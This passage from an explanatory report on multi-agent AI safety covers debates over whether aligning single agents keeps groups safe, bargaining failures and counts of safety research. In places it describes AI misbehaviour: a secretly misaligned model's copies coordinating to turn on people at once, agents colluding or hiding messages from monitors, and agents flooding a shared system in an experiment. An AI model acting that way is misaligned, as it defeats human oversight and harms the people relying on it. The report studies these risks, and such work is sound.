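Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up instead of dropping out, and the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, she soon rejoins the group, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It may be easier to keep her away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing hers.

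In the production web, competitive pressure to produce keeps everything on course. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would leave that pressure in place, so Critch wants researchers to look for ways to reduce it as well as to align each agent. He worries that few people think technically about both extinction and group processes, though he names the 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues as a welcome exception.

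### Would a loyal agent let it happen?

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, thought that the story mostly described ordinary misalignment. He asked why a company whose AI systems served its shareholders would maximise production and then fail to pay them, and why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong. In his view, if food and oxygen ran short, loyal systems should work as hard to secure them as the machines in the story work to keep the electricity on.

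Critch replied that the boards themselves would have reduced their oversight. Suppose an AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board every week. Rival companies drop such meetings and move faster, so this board drops them too, even though the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind. Overfishing has the same structure, and competition law might stop the boards from agreeing to keep the meetings.

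He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. That calculation is too strict for a real company, because it assumes that every decision must be right and that nobody corrects mistakes. But it explains why he distrusts a "nearly aligned" system that makes millions of unsupervised decisions.

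Christiano refused to call such a system aligned. To him, an AI that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants was a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The disagreement was therefore partly about the meaning of "aligned". Another participant suggested that it was really about how hard the checks are. If a few people could realign the AI in a couple of days, the boards have a coordination problem, because they know what to do but can't agree to do it. If realigning it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, the boards mainly lack an easier way to align AI systems.

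They also disagreed about costs. Critch feared that companies that care only about growth would crowd out those that also care about people. Christiano thought caring about people would cost too little for this to matter. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and one family saved only 95%, the family's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31%, because the family ends up with roughly 6,900 times its original wealth instead of 10,000 times, which makes his case slightly stronger than he claimed.

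Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny, but thought that ruthless groups could gain an early lead and that others would copy them to keep up. Christiano asked where the early lead would come from, since people who care about human welfare can also invest in gaining influence. He asked Critch to explain concretely why, for example, American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their countries could, when a firm that gave away its know-how would lose business. Critch answered that the parts of each company that bargained best would tend to be fast and to have simple aims. This didn't settle the matter, because competition explains why the companies automate but not, by itself, why loyal machines would stop serving their owners.

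### Advisers, governments and flash wars

Carl Shulman, another participant, made the strongest case that good single-agent alignment would be enough. He argued that a handful of governments can coerce the companies in their territory, and that these governments have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest and very capable, those advisers would warn leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them and everybody else. Shulman thought the warning would frighten leaders into wanting to bargain, and that there would be few enough of them to do it. He was sceptical of technical work on groups of learning agents, because aligned systems could do that work once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems come earlier, between the people developing AI.

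Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity dies out this century through a race between cultures to give up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system takes over.

The thread's best counterexample to Shulman adapts another of Critch's stories, the "flash war". In Critch's version, two countries each set up a system that answers any perceived attack with total destruction, and one of the systems malfunctions. In the adaptation, the AI systems sincerely try to help their governments, but they aren't very good at bargaining. They recommend hair-trigger threats and honestly assure their leaders that this is safe. A crisis sets off the threatened attacks, and the war moves too fast for anyone to step in.

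Shulman doubted that leaders would hand irreversible decisions to systems so bad at forecasting disaster. The other participant replied that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well at everything else. They added that if leaders could correctly judge how well their systems handle conflict, that might be because researchers had already built the tests. This is a good reply to the general hope that assistants will help, because somebody has to find out beforehand what the assistants are bad at.

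Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, offered a cautious version of the argument for waiting. She argued that if people can align individual systems, they can ask those systems to design more cooperative ones. An uncooperative system would have a reason to change itself if it thought there was some chance its rivals would do the same. She called this plausible and wanted more research on it. But she also said that a world with many AI systems might need extra technical work, because systems aligned with different users could end up in outcomes that are bad for all of them.

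Christiano and Critch disagreed less than the length of their discussion suggests. Christiano agreed that people who are better at making deals would cope better with almost any threat to their survival, but he thought that bargaining between reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like bargaining between people. He therefore preferred work on existing human institutions to work on groups of learning agents or on voting theory. Critch wanted newcomers to consider multi-agent problems, but he wasn't asking established alignment researchers to change subject. He argued that very large technology companies will try to make their systems obedient anyway. Rohin Shah reviewed the discussion and thought that fixing either alignment or coordination would make the production web implausible. He guessed that an extra technical researcher should choose alignment, but thought this mattered less than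 which subject the person found more interesting.

### Why better bargainers might still fail

The hope that later AI systems will resolve their own conflicts assumes that intelligence leads to agreement, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* disputes. Its example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when two governments that both dreaded nuclear war came close to starting one. It argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have been any safer, because two obstacles to agreement have little to do with intelligence.

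There may be several good deals, and each side may prefer a different one. Suppose AI agents run the power grids of two neighbouring regions, North and South, and need a common rule for sharing electricity in a shortage. They could share it equally or by population, and there are reasonable arguments for both. Suppose equal sharing is worth 8 to North and 2 to South, while sharing by population is worth 2 to North and 8 to South. If the agents choose different rules, both regions get 0.

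If the agents choose at the same moment, this game has an equilibrium in which each insists on its favourite rule 80% of the time. Insisting and giving way are then both worth 1.6 (8 × 0.2 and 2 × 0.8), so neither agent, however clever, can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They choose different rules 68% of the time, and each would be better off if they always settled on the other's favourite, which is worth 2.

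They could toss a coin, which would be worth 5 to each on average. But South may believe its rule is clearly fairer and demand better odds, and then they have to bargain over those too. Center on Long-Term Risk calls these incompatibility problems "all the way down", because any method for picking a solution favours somebody.

The other difficulty is that agents may start with different beliefs. One may think its threat is convincing while its opponent thinks it is a bluff. Facts alone won't always remove the difference, since an agent's beliefs about others can depend on accidents of its training, such as which opponents it practised against.

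Developers may find it easier to agree today because they know less. In the power-grid example, if each developer thinks either rule is equally likely to favour its own future agent, it expects 5 from both rules and cares only that the developers choose the same one. A developer that is 60% sure which rule will favour its agent expects 5.6 from that rule and 4.4 from the other, a gap of 1.2, whereas the agents will later face a gap of 6. Developers could agree on compatible training methods or build one joint system. By the time capable agents exist, their training may have fixed what they regard as a fair deal.

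The regress argument is a good reason not to assume that the problem will solve itself, but a weaker reason to think that it won't. People face the same endless regress whenever they negotiate, and they still reach agreements most of the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that many advanced agents might be reasonable enough to reach agreements too, and claims only that nobody can count on it. Developers also face their own bargaining problem, and in a close race they may fix their designs before seeing what their rivals chose.

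Its evidence that separate development leads to clashing ideas of fairness comes from studies of people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42–48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies also found that people cooperated less with players from other cultures than with players from their own. The article treats this as only weak evidence, since distrust of strangers could produce the same result.

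### If the agents are mostly alike

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave a different reason in 2020 for worrying less about conflict between AI systems. He expected the first advanced systems to be very similar. The first owner would run many cheap copies, and most other organisations would buy access instead of paying to train their own. Those that competed would copy a method that already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would then use the first system to help build the next, so the next would resemble it. Agents that share a design, or even the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), should find it easy to cooperate, so he thought catastrophes from failed coordination or bargaining were relatively unlikely.

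A critic of the argument replied that systems with similar algorithms won't necessarily behave alike, because companies will fine-tune them on different data for different tasks. Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment is a small example, in which copies of one old model clashed after learning different traffic rules.

Even exact copies of an AI system can have incompatible goals if they act for different people. For example, one copy may try to get the last hospital bed for Ana while another tries to get it for Bruno. Hubinger accepted that systems aligned with different people would have such conflicts, but he thought them much less dangerous than bargaining between aligned and misaligned systems. He expected that aligned and misaligned systems would never exist side by side.

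Similarity also brings dangers, because every copy of a model shares its blind spots. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when such agents fail together, the failure can look like agreement. Suppose five AI inspectors each miss one dangerous fault in ten, and a manager sees five confident approvals whenever they all miss the same fault. That happens once in 100,000 faults if their mistakes are independent, but once in 10 if their mistakes are identical.

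Hubinger also warned that if the first advanced system were secretly misaligned, its copies could coordinate to turn on people all at once, without the early warning that a lone system would give by acting too soon. His argument implies that conflict is less likely and collusion more likely, which is a stronger reason to change which multi-agent problems researchers study than to leave all of them until later.

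### Leaving it to the market

If companies lose money when their agents can't work with others, they have a reason to fix the problem without help from safety researchers. Kosoy observed that once engineers know how to build cooperative agents, companies will want to use them, because agents that strike good deals earn more. Companies might also find solutions by trial and error. Two laboratories could release systems that interact badly and keep adjusting them until they work well together, without working out the theory.

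This is probably right about a good deal of miscoordination. A warehouse owner whose robots block each other's way loses money every day and can see why. Companies have less incentive to prevent conflict, because they may prefer an agent that drives a hard bargain and now and then loses a deal. In repeated dealings, a company may even gain by accepting a few failures to push the other side towards its preferred terms. With collusion, companies can have an incentive to leave the problem alone. The petrol stations whose pricing programs kept margins high had no commercial reason to complain, and the drivers who paid more had no say in the design.

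Trial and error also works less well if the first serious mistake is very large, or if the systems change before anyone understands what went wrong.

Critch used the same argument about incentives to give the opposite advice. He reasoned that companies will pay to make their own systems obedient, so single-agent alignment can do without the extra researcher. Christiano answered that in the production web the companies are trying to align their systems and failing. Market incentives can make a problem less neglected without solving it, whether the problem involves one agent or many.

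### Experiments that go out of date

Some people doubt that research on today's agents can teach us much about later ones. Anthropic's Alignment Science team wrote in 2025 that its research will matter only in a future that AI has already "radically transformed", and that many researchers struggle to find technical work that will still be useful then. The team was writing about AI safety in general, but the problem is probably worse for research on groups of agents. Researchers who study groups have to guess what later models will be like, as those who study a single model do, and also how many agents there will be, whom they will serve and how they will communicate.

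Hammond and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 were already dated when they appeared in February 2025. Results should hold for longer when they depend on the structure of an interaction, such as how fast an infection spreads through a network or what happens when two agents use different date formats.

Soto wants researchers to build simulated societies of AI agents and vary one feature at a time. They could test whether agents do better as a group when they can make binding promises, or how readily a model should obey its user when some users are malicious. They could also change the character of all the agents, or only a few, and measure how the whole society fares. Soto says the biggest worry about his proposal is that lab results may not carry over to the real world. Militaries have used war games for more than a century because theory alone predicts poorly, and here researchers could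 test the agents they are worried about instead of human stand-ins.

Researchers can run experiments from only a tiny fraction of the possible starting points, and they need AI help to make sense of the results. Giving the agents internet access makes an experiment more realistic but more dangerous. Soto also expects most findings to shift people's estimates a little and few to uncover a danger that nobody had thought of.

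He still wants to start now, because the tools and the judgement about which results to trust take time to develop. That is a convincing reason to build test environments and learn to use them, but a weaker one for running large, expensive studies of any particular model, since the next model may behave quite differently.

### Harms that no single company can fix

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a paper on its technical approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence. It sorted the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrated on the first two. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to a single person or system could have prevented. The paper set them aside partly because they often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't supply.

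This is a sensible way to limit a paper, and it doesn't imply that the harms are small or that other people should put off studying them. Someone could still conclude that multi-agent risk is a problem for lawyers and diplomats, and that engineers should work only on single systems. In the flash war, for instance, the two countries' distrust of each other matters as much as the faulty detector, and a better detector wouldn't remove it.

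Critch thinks engineers still have work to do there. He complains that social scientists have discovered and promoted most of the ideas about such processes, while few people have asked how to build AI systems differently in response. Two countries can reach an agreement more easily if each can check what the other's systems are doing, and someone has to invent ways to do that. Some researchers at Google DeepMind didn't keep to the division either. Eight months later, Tomašev and colleagues there proposed ways to monitor and restrict dealings between agents.

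### A year of work now or a year later

Several of these disagreements are mainly about timing, and a small calculation with invented numbers can show which assumptions matter. Suppose a researcher, Priya, has one year to work on preventing runaway feedback between the agents that book hospital beds. She can do the work now, or wait until AI systems can do much of the research with her.

If the danger arrives before that help does, a year spent now cuts the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. If it arrives afterwards, the same year cuts the chance by only 0.5 points, because half of her findings will be out of date. A year spent later, with AI help, cuts the chance by 4 points, but it achieves nothing if the danger has already arrived. Let p be the probability that the danger comes before the help. The expected benefits, in percentage points, are

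now = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5

later = (1 − p) × 4.

The last column of the table changes one assumption. When AI help becomes cheap, many other people will have it too, so perhaps three quarters of the work Priya would do later will get done without her. That reduces what her later year adds from 4 points to 1.

| Chance that the danger comes first (p) | A year now | A year later | A year later, if others would do three quarters of it |
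|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Waiting is better until p reaches about 78% if nobody else would do the later work, but only until about 33% if others would do most of it. In general, if a later year is worth m points and a year spent now is still worth d points after the help arrives, the break-even probability is (m − d)/(1 + m − d) when m is larger than d. Otherwise, waiting is never better. Kosoy and Shulman in effect expect m to be large, because aligned systems will be able to do this research themselves. But if those systems would do it whether or not Priya joined in, her later year is worth little, and this argument gives her no reason to wait.

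Other assumptions change the result as much. Early accidents may be milder because they involve weaker agents. If a disaster before the help arrives is only a tenth as bad as one after it, the 33% threshold rises to about 83%. But Priya's early work might also help the people who come later, for example by giving them working test environments. If that is worth another 0.5 points whenever the danger comes late, a year now is at least as good as a year later, whatever p is. An industry standard that becomes hard to replace, which Dafoe and colleagues worry about, would also favour starting early because it would reduce what a later year can achieve.

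Unlike Priya, a field doesn't have to choose one date. The first few people to work on a subject usually find the easiest results, so it can make sense for some researchers to start now even when most should wait. Nobody has a good estimate of p, and faster progress in AI wouldn't necessarily change it much, since it would both bring capable research help and put more agents into use sooner.

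## How much multi-agent safety research there is

Whether multi-agent safety work can wait depends partly on how much of it people already do. Hammond and colleagues called the subject understudied without counting anything, but others have counted company papers, conference papers, research projects and staff. Multi-agent work makes up a small share of AI safety research in every count, though the exact share depends on what each count included. A small share may still be enough.

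### No company papers out of 80

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted into 11 kinds of research. None of the papers were about multi-agent safety. Thirty-one were about improving the human feedback that developers use in training, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model reasons by studying its internal numbers.

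This is the starkest figure supporting the claim of neglect, but it depends heavily on how the researchers searched. They looked for papers on the three companies' websites and searched a large preprint archive for papers with certain safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read each title and abstract and put the paper in the category that fitted best.

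This method missed relevant work, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for testing tendencies such as cooperation in groups of agents. The title "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms, so the paper wasn't counted. Other papers with DeepMind authors were excluded because the first author worked elsewhere. The company also had a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team, which didn't describe its work as safety research.

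These omissions probably affect multi-agent work more than most subjects. Papers on aligning language models usually have a word like "alignment" or "safety" in the title, but a paper from the older field of multi-agent systems on whether agents share a resource fairly may never use either word, even if its result matters a great deal for safety.

Assigning each paper to one category also hides some multi-agent safety research. Delaney and colleagues put debate under human feedback, although they warn that it could fail if the debaters collude. A paper that tested for such collusion would be relevant to both human feedback and multi-agent safety, but they could count it under only one.

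### AI control had no papers either

None of the same 80 papers covered AI control, meaning methods for preventing a model from causing harm even if it is inclined to. In one such method, a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's code for hidden flaws. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly about control, by Greenblatt and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

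Despite this zero, control did not stay neglected. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of research, lists 22 papers and posts on control from the year to November 2025. It names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the groups involved, along with Redwood and the British government's AI Security Institute. The important early work came from outside the three companies, so a count of company papers missed it, and the companies became interested soon afterwards.

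The zero for multi-agent safety could mislead in the same way. It shows that these companies published little work under that name in those 31 months. Universities and nonprofits may have done more, and the companies may have started since. The comparison with control shows only that a count like this can't be used to predict whether a subject is about to grow, not that multi-agent safety will grow as control did.

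Company papers are also a poor guide to how much funding a research area gets. Only two of the 80 papers were about "safety by design", the attempt to build AI systems that are safe for principled reasons instead of testing them afterwards. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the British government's research agency ARIA had already committed £59 million to a programme in that area.

### Forty-five conference papers

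A newer and much larger count, published in July 2026, used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The model identified AI safety papers from their titles and abstracts and assigned each one to one of 17 safety subjects. Of the 2,328 safety papers it identified, 45 (1.9%) were about multi-agent safety and 657 (28%) were about interpretability.

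The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 370 in 2024. ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place. About 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. Hammond and colleagues say the neglect is partly because groups of advanced agents were rare, but the 1.9% figure mostly covers years in which companies were already building such groups.

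Multi-agent safety nevertheless ranked ninth of the 17 subjects by number of papers, because most of the subjects were small. The six largest accounted for 89% of the papers.

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Scalable oversight, which includes ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
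| Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| AI control | 9 |
| Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave | 5 |

Interpretability has 15 times as many papers as multi-agent risks, so someone who thinks the two deserve about equal work can reasonably call multi-agent risks neglected. These figures give weaker support to the claim that multi-agent risks are more neglected than scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Scheming is one of the most discussed dangers in the field and has 34 papers.

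The language model labeled each paper as safety research or not and gave it a single subject, and either label could lower the multi-agent figure. It would probably have labeled a study like Melting Pot as general AI research unless the abstract mentioned some danger. It could also have put a paper on colluding debaters under scalable oversight, and one on instructions that hijack agents and spread between them under red-teaming, where researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

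These choices could change the total a lot. Scalable oversight, red-teaming and robustness to attack together have 748 papers. If one in 20 of those were about interactions between agents, the multi-agent total would rise from 45 to 82, which is still only 3.5% of the safety papers.

The count also omits AAMAS, the multi-agent systems conference, which accepted 531 full papers and extended abstracts in 2026. If only one in 20 of those concerned harm from interacting agents, that would be about 27 in one year, compared with 45 in eight years at the three machine learning conferences. Nobody has sorted the AAMAS papers this way, so the one in 20 is only an illustration. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and reports such as Hammond and colleagues' too, which the team that made it calls an important limitation.

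Even if the search had been perfect, finding no multi-agent safety papers from the companies would be weak evidence that they cared less about the subject than other researchers did. If they had published such papers at the same rate as the conferences, 1.9%, a random set of 80 of their papers would contain about 1.5 on average, and would contain none about one time in five.

### The people and projects behind the papers

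Arb Research counted by project instead. Its reviewers went through a year of alignment preprints, posts on a specialist forum and discussion on Twitter. They kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links, grouped them into research agendas, and roughly estimated the full-time staff for many of the agendas. They call the review "shallow" because they spent only about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the subjects.

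The 2025 edition has a new top-level section called "Multi-agent first", with six agendas. The review's editor added it because many people new to AI safety were treating interactions between agents as the main problem. The last column of the table uses the earlier distinction between multi-agent risk and multi-principal alignment.

| Agenda | Papers and posts | Full-time staff | Closest kind of work |
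|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10 | Multi-agent risk |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 | Multi-agent risk |
| Aligned to who? | 9 | 5–15 | Multi-principal alignment |
| Aligning to the social contract | 8 | 5–10 | Multi-principal alignment |
| Aligning to context | 8 | 5 | Fitting AI into human roles and institutions |
| Aligning what? | 13 | 5–10 | Mixed, including AI economies and conflicting drives inside one AI |

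The section has 62 papers and posts and 40–65 full-time staff in total, but only the two agendas about "multiple AIs" are mainly about what Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risk. Those two have 24 papers and posts and 20–25 staff, so quoting the section's totals would make the subject look more than twice as large as it is.

Even 20–25 may be too high, because at least five people, including Lewis Hammond and Vincent Conitzer, appear under both agendas, and the estimates may count them twice. But the review leaves out most work that doesn't present itself as AI safety, so it would miss a university economist who studies collusion between pricing programs. It also lists some relevant work in other sections, including five papers on whether models can hide messages in their outputs, as colluding agents might.

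A figure of 20–25 is consistent with the claim in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that no more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on emergent multi-agent failures. Neither number comes from a checkable list of names, but together they make it reasonable to believe that there are tens of specialists. This supports the simplest sense of "understudied", that hardly anybody works on the subject.

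The three counts differ in their methods, but they agree about some things.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Conference count | Arb Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 80 company papers | 2,328 conference papers | About 770 entries outside the sections on companies |
| Period | January 2022 to July 2024 | 2019 to 2026 | December 2024 to November 2025 |
| Multi-agent risk | 0 | 45 (1.9%) | 24 (3.1%) |
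| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) | 202 (26%) |
| AI control | 0 | 9 (0.4%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The 770 is the sum across all the review's agendas, and it counts some papers more than once. Interpretability makes up about a quarter of the work in every column, which suggests that the three groups who did the counting had a broadly similar idea of what safety research is. Multi-agent risk never makes up more than about 3%. This is fairly good evidence that it gets a small share of safety research, though the counts don't show what share it should get.

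In the last two columns, control has a fifth as many conference papers as multi-agent safety but nearly as many entries in Arb Research's catalogue. Control researchers may prefer to publish preprints and blog posts, or the conferences may lag behind. Either way, conference papers alone would give the wrong idea of how the two subjects compare in 2025.

### What a count of papers leaves out

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety work of AI companies, recommended the 2024 count but called counting papers crude, because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper (Stein-Perlman 2024, *IAPS*). In the comments on his post, Ryan Greenblatt, whose paper on control the count had mentioned, agreed that counting wasn't a good strategy.

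Counting papers on multi-agent safety doesn't measure how much each one contributes. A short experiment with two copies of an old model counts as one paper, and so does a test environment that a hundred other groups go on to use. If most of the 45 conference papers are like the experiment, the subject is getting less useful research than the count implies, but if a few are like the test environment, it is getting more. Finding out would require reading the papers.

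The counts may also have missed papers on the subjects they seem to cover best. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said the preliminary data for the 2024 count missed about half of what his company had published on interpretability in that period. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link on the company's website. He left them out because adding them for only one company would have been inconsistent. That was fair, but it means the count depends on how each company runs its website as well as on what its researchers do.

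Conmy also complained that the human feedback category was too wide, taking in nearly any paper that mentions "aligning" a model after its initial training. A wide category increases the total, which lowers every other subject's percentage. If Delaney and colleagues had left out half of those 31 papers, interpretability's share would have risen from 24% to about 29% with the same number of interpretability papers.

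Some research is never published. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep research on resisting attacks to themselves, because publishing it could help attackers. Companies that sell agents probably test how several agents work together, but they have little reason to share the results with competitors.

Automated methods introduce different errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry in the 2025 review, reported that three of the papers listed there had correct links but titles that didn't match any real work. The mistake didn't change the number of entries, but it is a reason to check a sample by hand before relying on small differences, such as the one between 45 papers on multi-agent safety and 53 on monitoring.

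### What experts would fund

None of these counts compares the amount of research with the danger. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It was published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that also published the 2024 count. The survey asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025.

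Each respondent chose one or more broad categories in which they had expertise, then rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

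O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76. All six areas in the category "multi-agent interactions" ranked in the top 18.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
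| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| 11 | Safety and emergent functionality | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 7 |
| 16 | Transparency, information asymmetries and communication | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4–5 |
| 17 | Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 | 5–7 |
| 18 | Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 | 6 |

The exact ranks mean little because there were so few raters. Seven people rated multi-agent metrics for importance and tractability. If one importance score and one tractability score had been 3 instead of 5, the area's promise score would have fallen to about 15.98 and its rank from 7th to 20th. All six areas did well, which is more informative than their exact ranks, though the same few people probably rated most of them.

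The bigger problem is that different people rated different subjects. The survey organisers mainly invited people who had written the example papers for each area, and respondents then chose the categories they knew best. The people who rated research on collusion had therefore probably chosen to study it or something close to it. Nobody had to say whether collusion matters more than, for example, tests for biological weapons, which a separate small group rated.

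But specialists don't always rate their own subject highly. The three people who rated "double descent", a puzzle in the theory of how neural networks learn, gave it an average of 2 for importance. The three areas in the category "cooperative AI and mechanism design" also scored low, coming 56th, 57th and 64th, and the one that covers mechanism design and communication between agents got only 2.8 for importance. So the high scores for the multi-agent areas probably reflect more than specialists' loyalty to their own subject.

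The high-scoring category covers dangers that Hammond and colleagues list, such as collusion, network effects and attacks on groups of agents. The low-scoring category is closer to what Dafoe and colleagues wanted researchers to build, such as incentives and protocols for cooperation. The two categories differ much more in importance (their areas average about 4.4 and 3.0) than in tractability (about 4.0 and 3.6). Respondents seem to have thought that $10 million could achieve nearly as much in the low-scoring category, but that the results would do much less to prevent severe harm.

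## Whether aligning each agent makes the group safe

Game theory shows that a group of AI agents can fail even when each one serves its principal perfectly. By the available counts, multi-agent risk gets at most about 3% of safety research. That could be enough if aligning each agent always made the group safe, because the other research would then solve the problem too. In experiments, groups of today's agents have often behaved worse than single agents, but the cause is harder to establish because nobody has perfectly aligned agents to test.

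### Two loyal agents and two poorer principals

Nadia and Omar each run a haulage firm, and each uses an AI agent to book unloading slots at the same port. Every day, an agent can book the one slot its firm needs, or book several and cancel the spares at the last minute. Spare slots let a firm send its lorries whenever it likes, but they lengthen the other firm's queue. The table gives each firm's daily profit in euros, with Nadia's first.

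| | Omar's agent books one | Omar's agent books several |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's agent books one | 300, 300 | 0, 500 |
| Nadia's agent books several | 500, 0 | 100, 100 |

As in the fishery, the selfish choice pays more whatever the other side does. Booking several slots earns Nadia €500 instead of €300 if Omar's agent books one, and €100 instead of nothing if it books several. An agent that pursues exactly Nadia's goals and never miscalculates will therefore book several, and so will Omar's. Each firm then earns €100 a day, when both would have earned €300 with less diligent agents that booked only one slot each.

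Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish the control problem, where an agent fails to act as its principal wants, from the cooperation problem, where agents fail to work well together. They show that solving the control problem does not limit the damage from the cooperation problem. Even if every agent is perfectly loyal and competent, a game's only equilibrium can leave the principals arbitrarily far below the best average outcome they could achieve.

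In their own example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beachfront road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers the value for each car, by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. Sending one car on the beachfront road would raise the average to 4, but on a single trip that car would get only 2 instead of 3. If the cars meet every morning, they can take turns and average 4 each.

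Real agents have fallen into something like the port's trap. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they began checking the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

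### What would change the result

Suppose the two agents meet at the port every day, and each books several slots forever once the other has done so. Cheating then gains €200 once and loses €200 on every later day. By the rule for repeated games given earlier, booking one slot pays if the agents value tomorrow's profit at least half as much as today's. But repetition doesn't guarantee this outcome. Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

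The firms could also sign a contract under which a firm that books several slots pays the other €250. If the other agent books one slot, booking several now earns €250, less than the €300 from booking one. If the other agent books several, booking one earns €250 in compensation, more than the €100 from booking several. Any penalty above €200 makes booking one slot the best choice whatever the other agent does. Somebody still has to notice the spare bookings and make the firm pay. Akbir Khan warns that people tend to set up enforcement bodies after the damage is done (*Why multi-agent safety is important*, a post written in a partly adversarial collaboration with Robert Kirk). Even with such a body in place, the parties have reason to cheat, as countries might by lying about their emissions.

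Inspection could work without a contract. Suppose each agent can examine the other's plan before it books, and will book one slot unless it spots a plan to cheat. Suppose also that it spots such plans with probability r and never mistakes an honest plan for a dishonest one. A cheat then earns €100 with probability r and €500 otherwise, which averages 500 − 400r. Honesty earns €300, so it earns at least as much as cheating when r is at least ½. That detection rate is modest, but knowing another agent well enough is hard in practice. Khan describes methods an agent can use to steer its opponents towards cooperation, and notes that they worked only when the agent already knew its opponent's internal numbers or how that opponent learned.

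Finally, the owners could tell their agents to care about the other firm. If both agents value a euro of the other firm's profit at 67 cents or more of their own firm's, each does best by booking one slot, whatever the other does. If they value it at only 50 cents, each prefers to book several slots when the other books one (a value of 500 against 450), and one slot when the other books several (250 against 150). One firm then earns €500 and the other nothing. If Nadia's agent cares about the other firm and Omar's doesn't, his books several slots every day and hers books one, so she earns €100 a day less than she would with a selfish agent.

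Of these remedies, only telling the agents to care about the other owner changes what they pursue, and whether that counts as better alignment depends on the owners. If Nadia already cares about Omar, an agent that ignores him was misaligned from the start. If she doesn't, an agent that gives up her profit for his is less aligned with her, even if everyone else welcomes it. Repetition, contracts and inspection don't change the agents' aims. They require things that an agent's loyalty to its owner can't supply, such as lasting identities, a court, or access to another firm's plans. A clever agent might propose the contract, as Christiano expected aligned assistants to do, but it couldn't enforce it alone.

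### Properties that hold for each agent but not for the group

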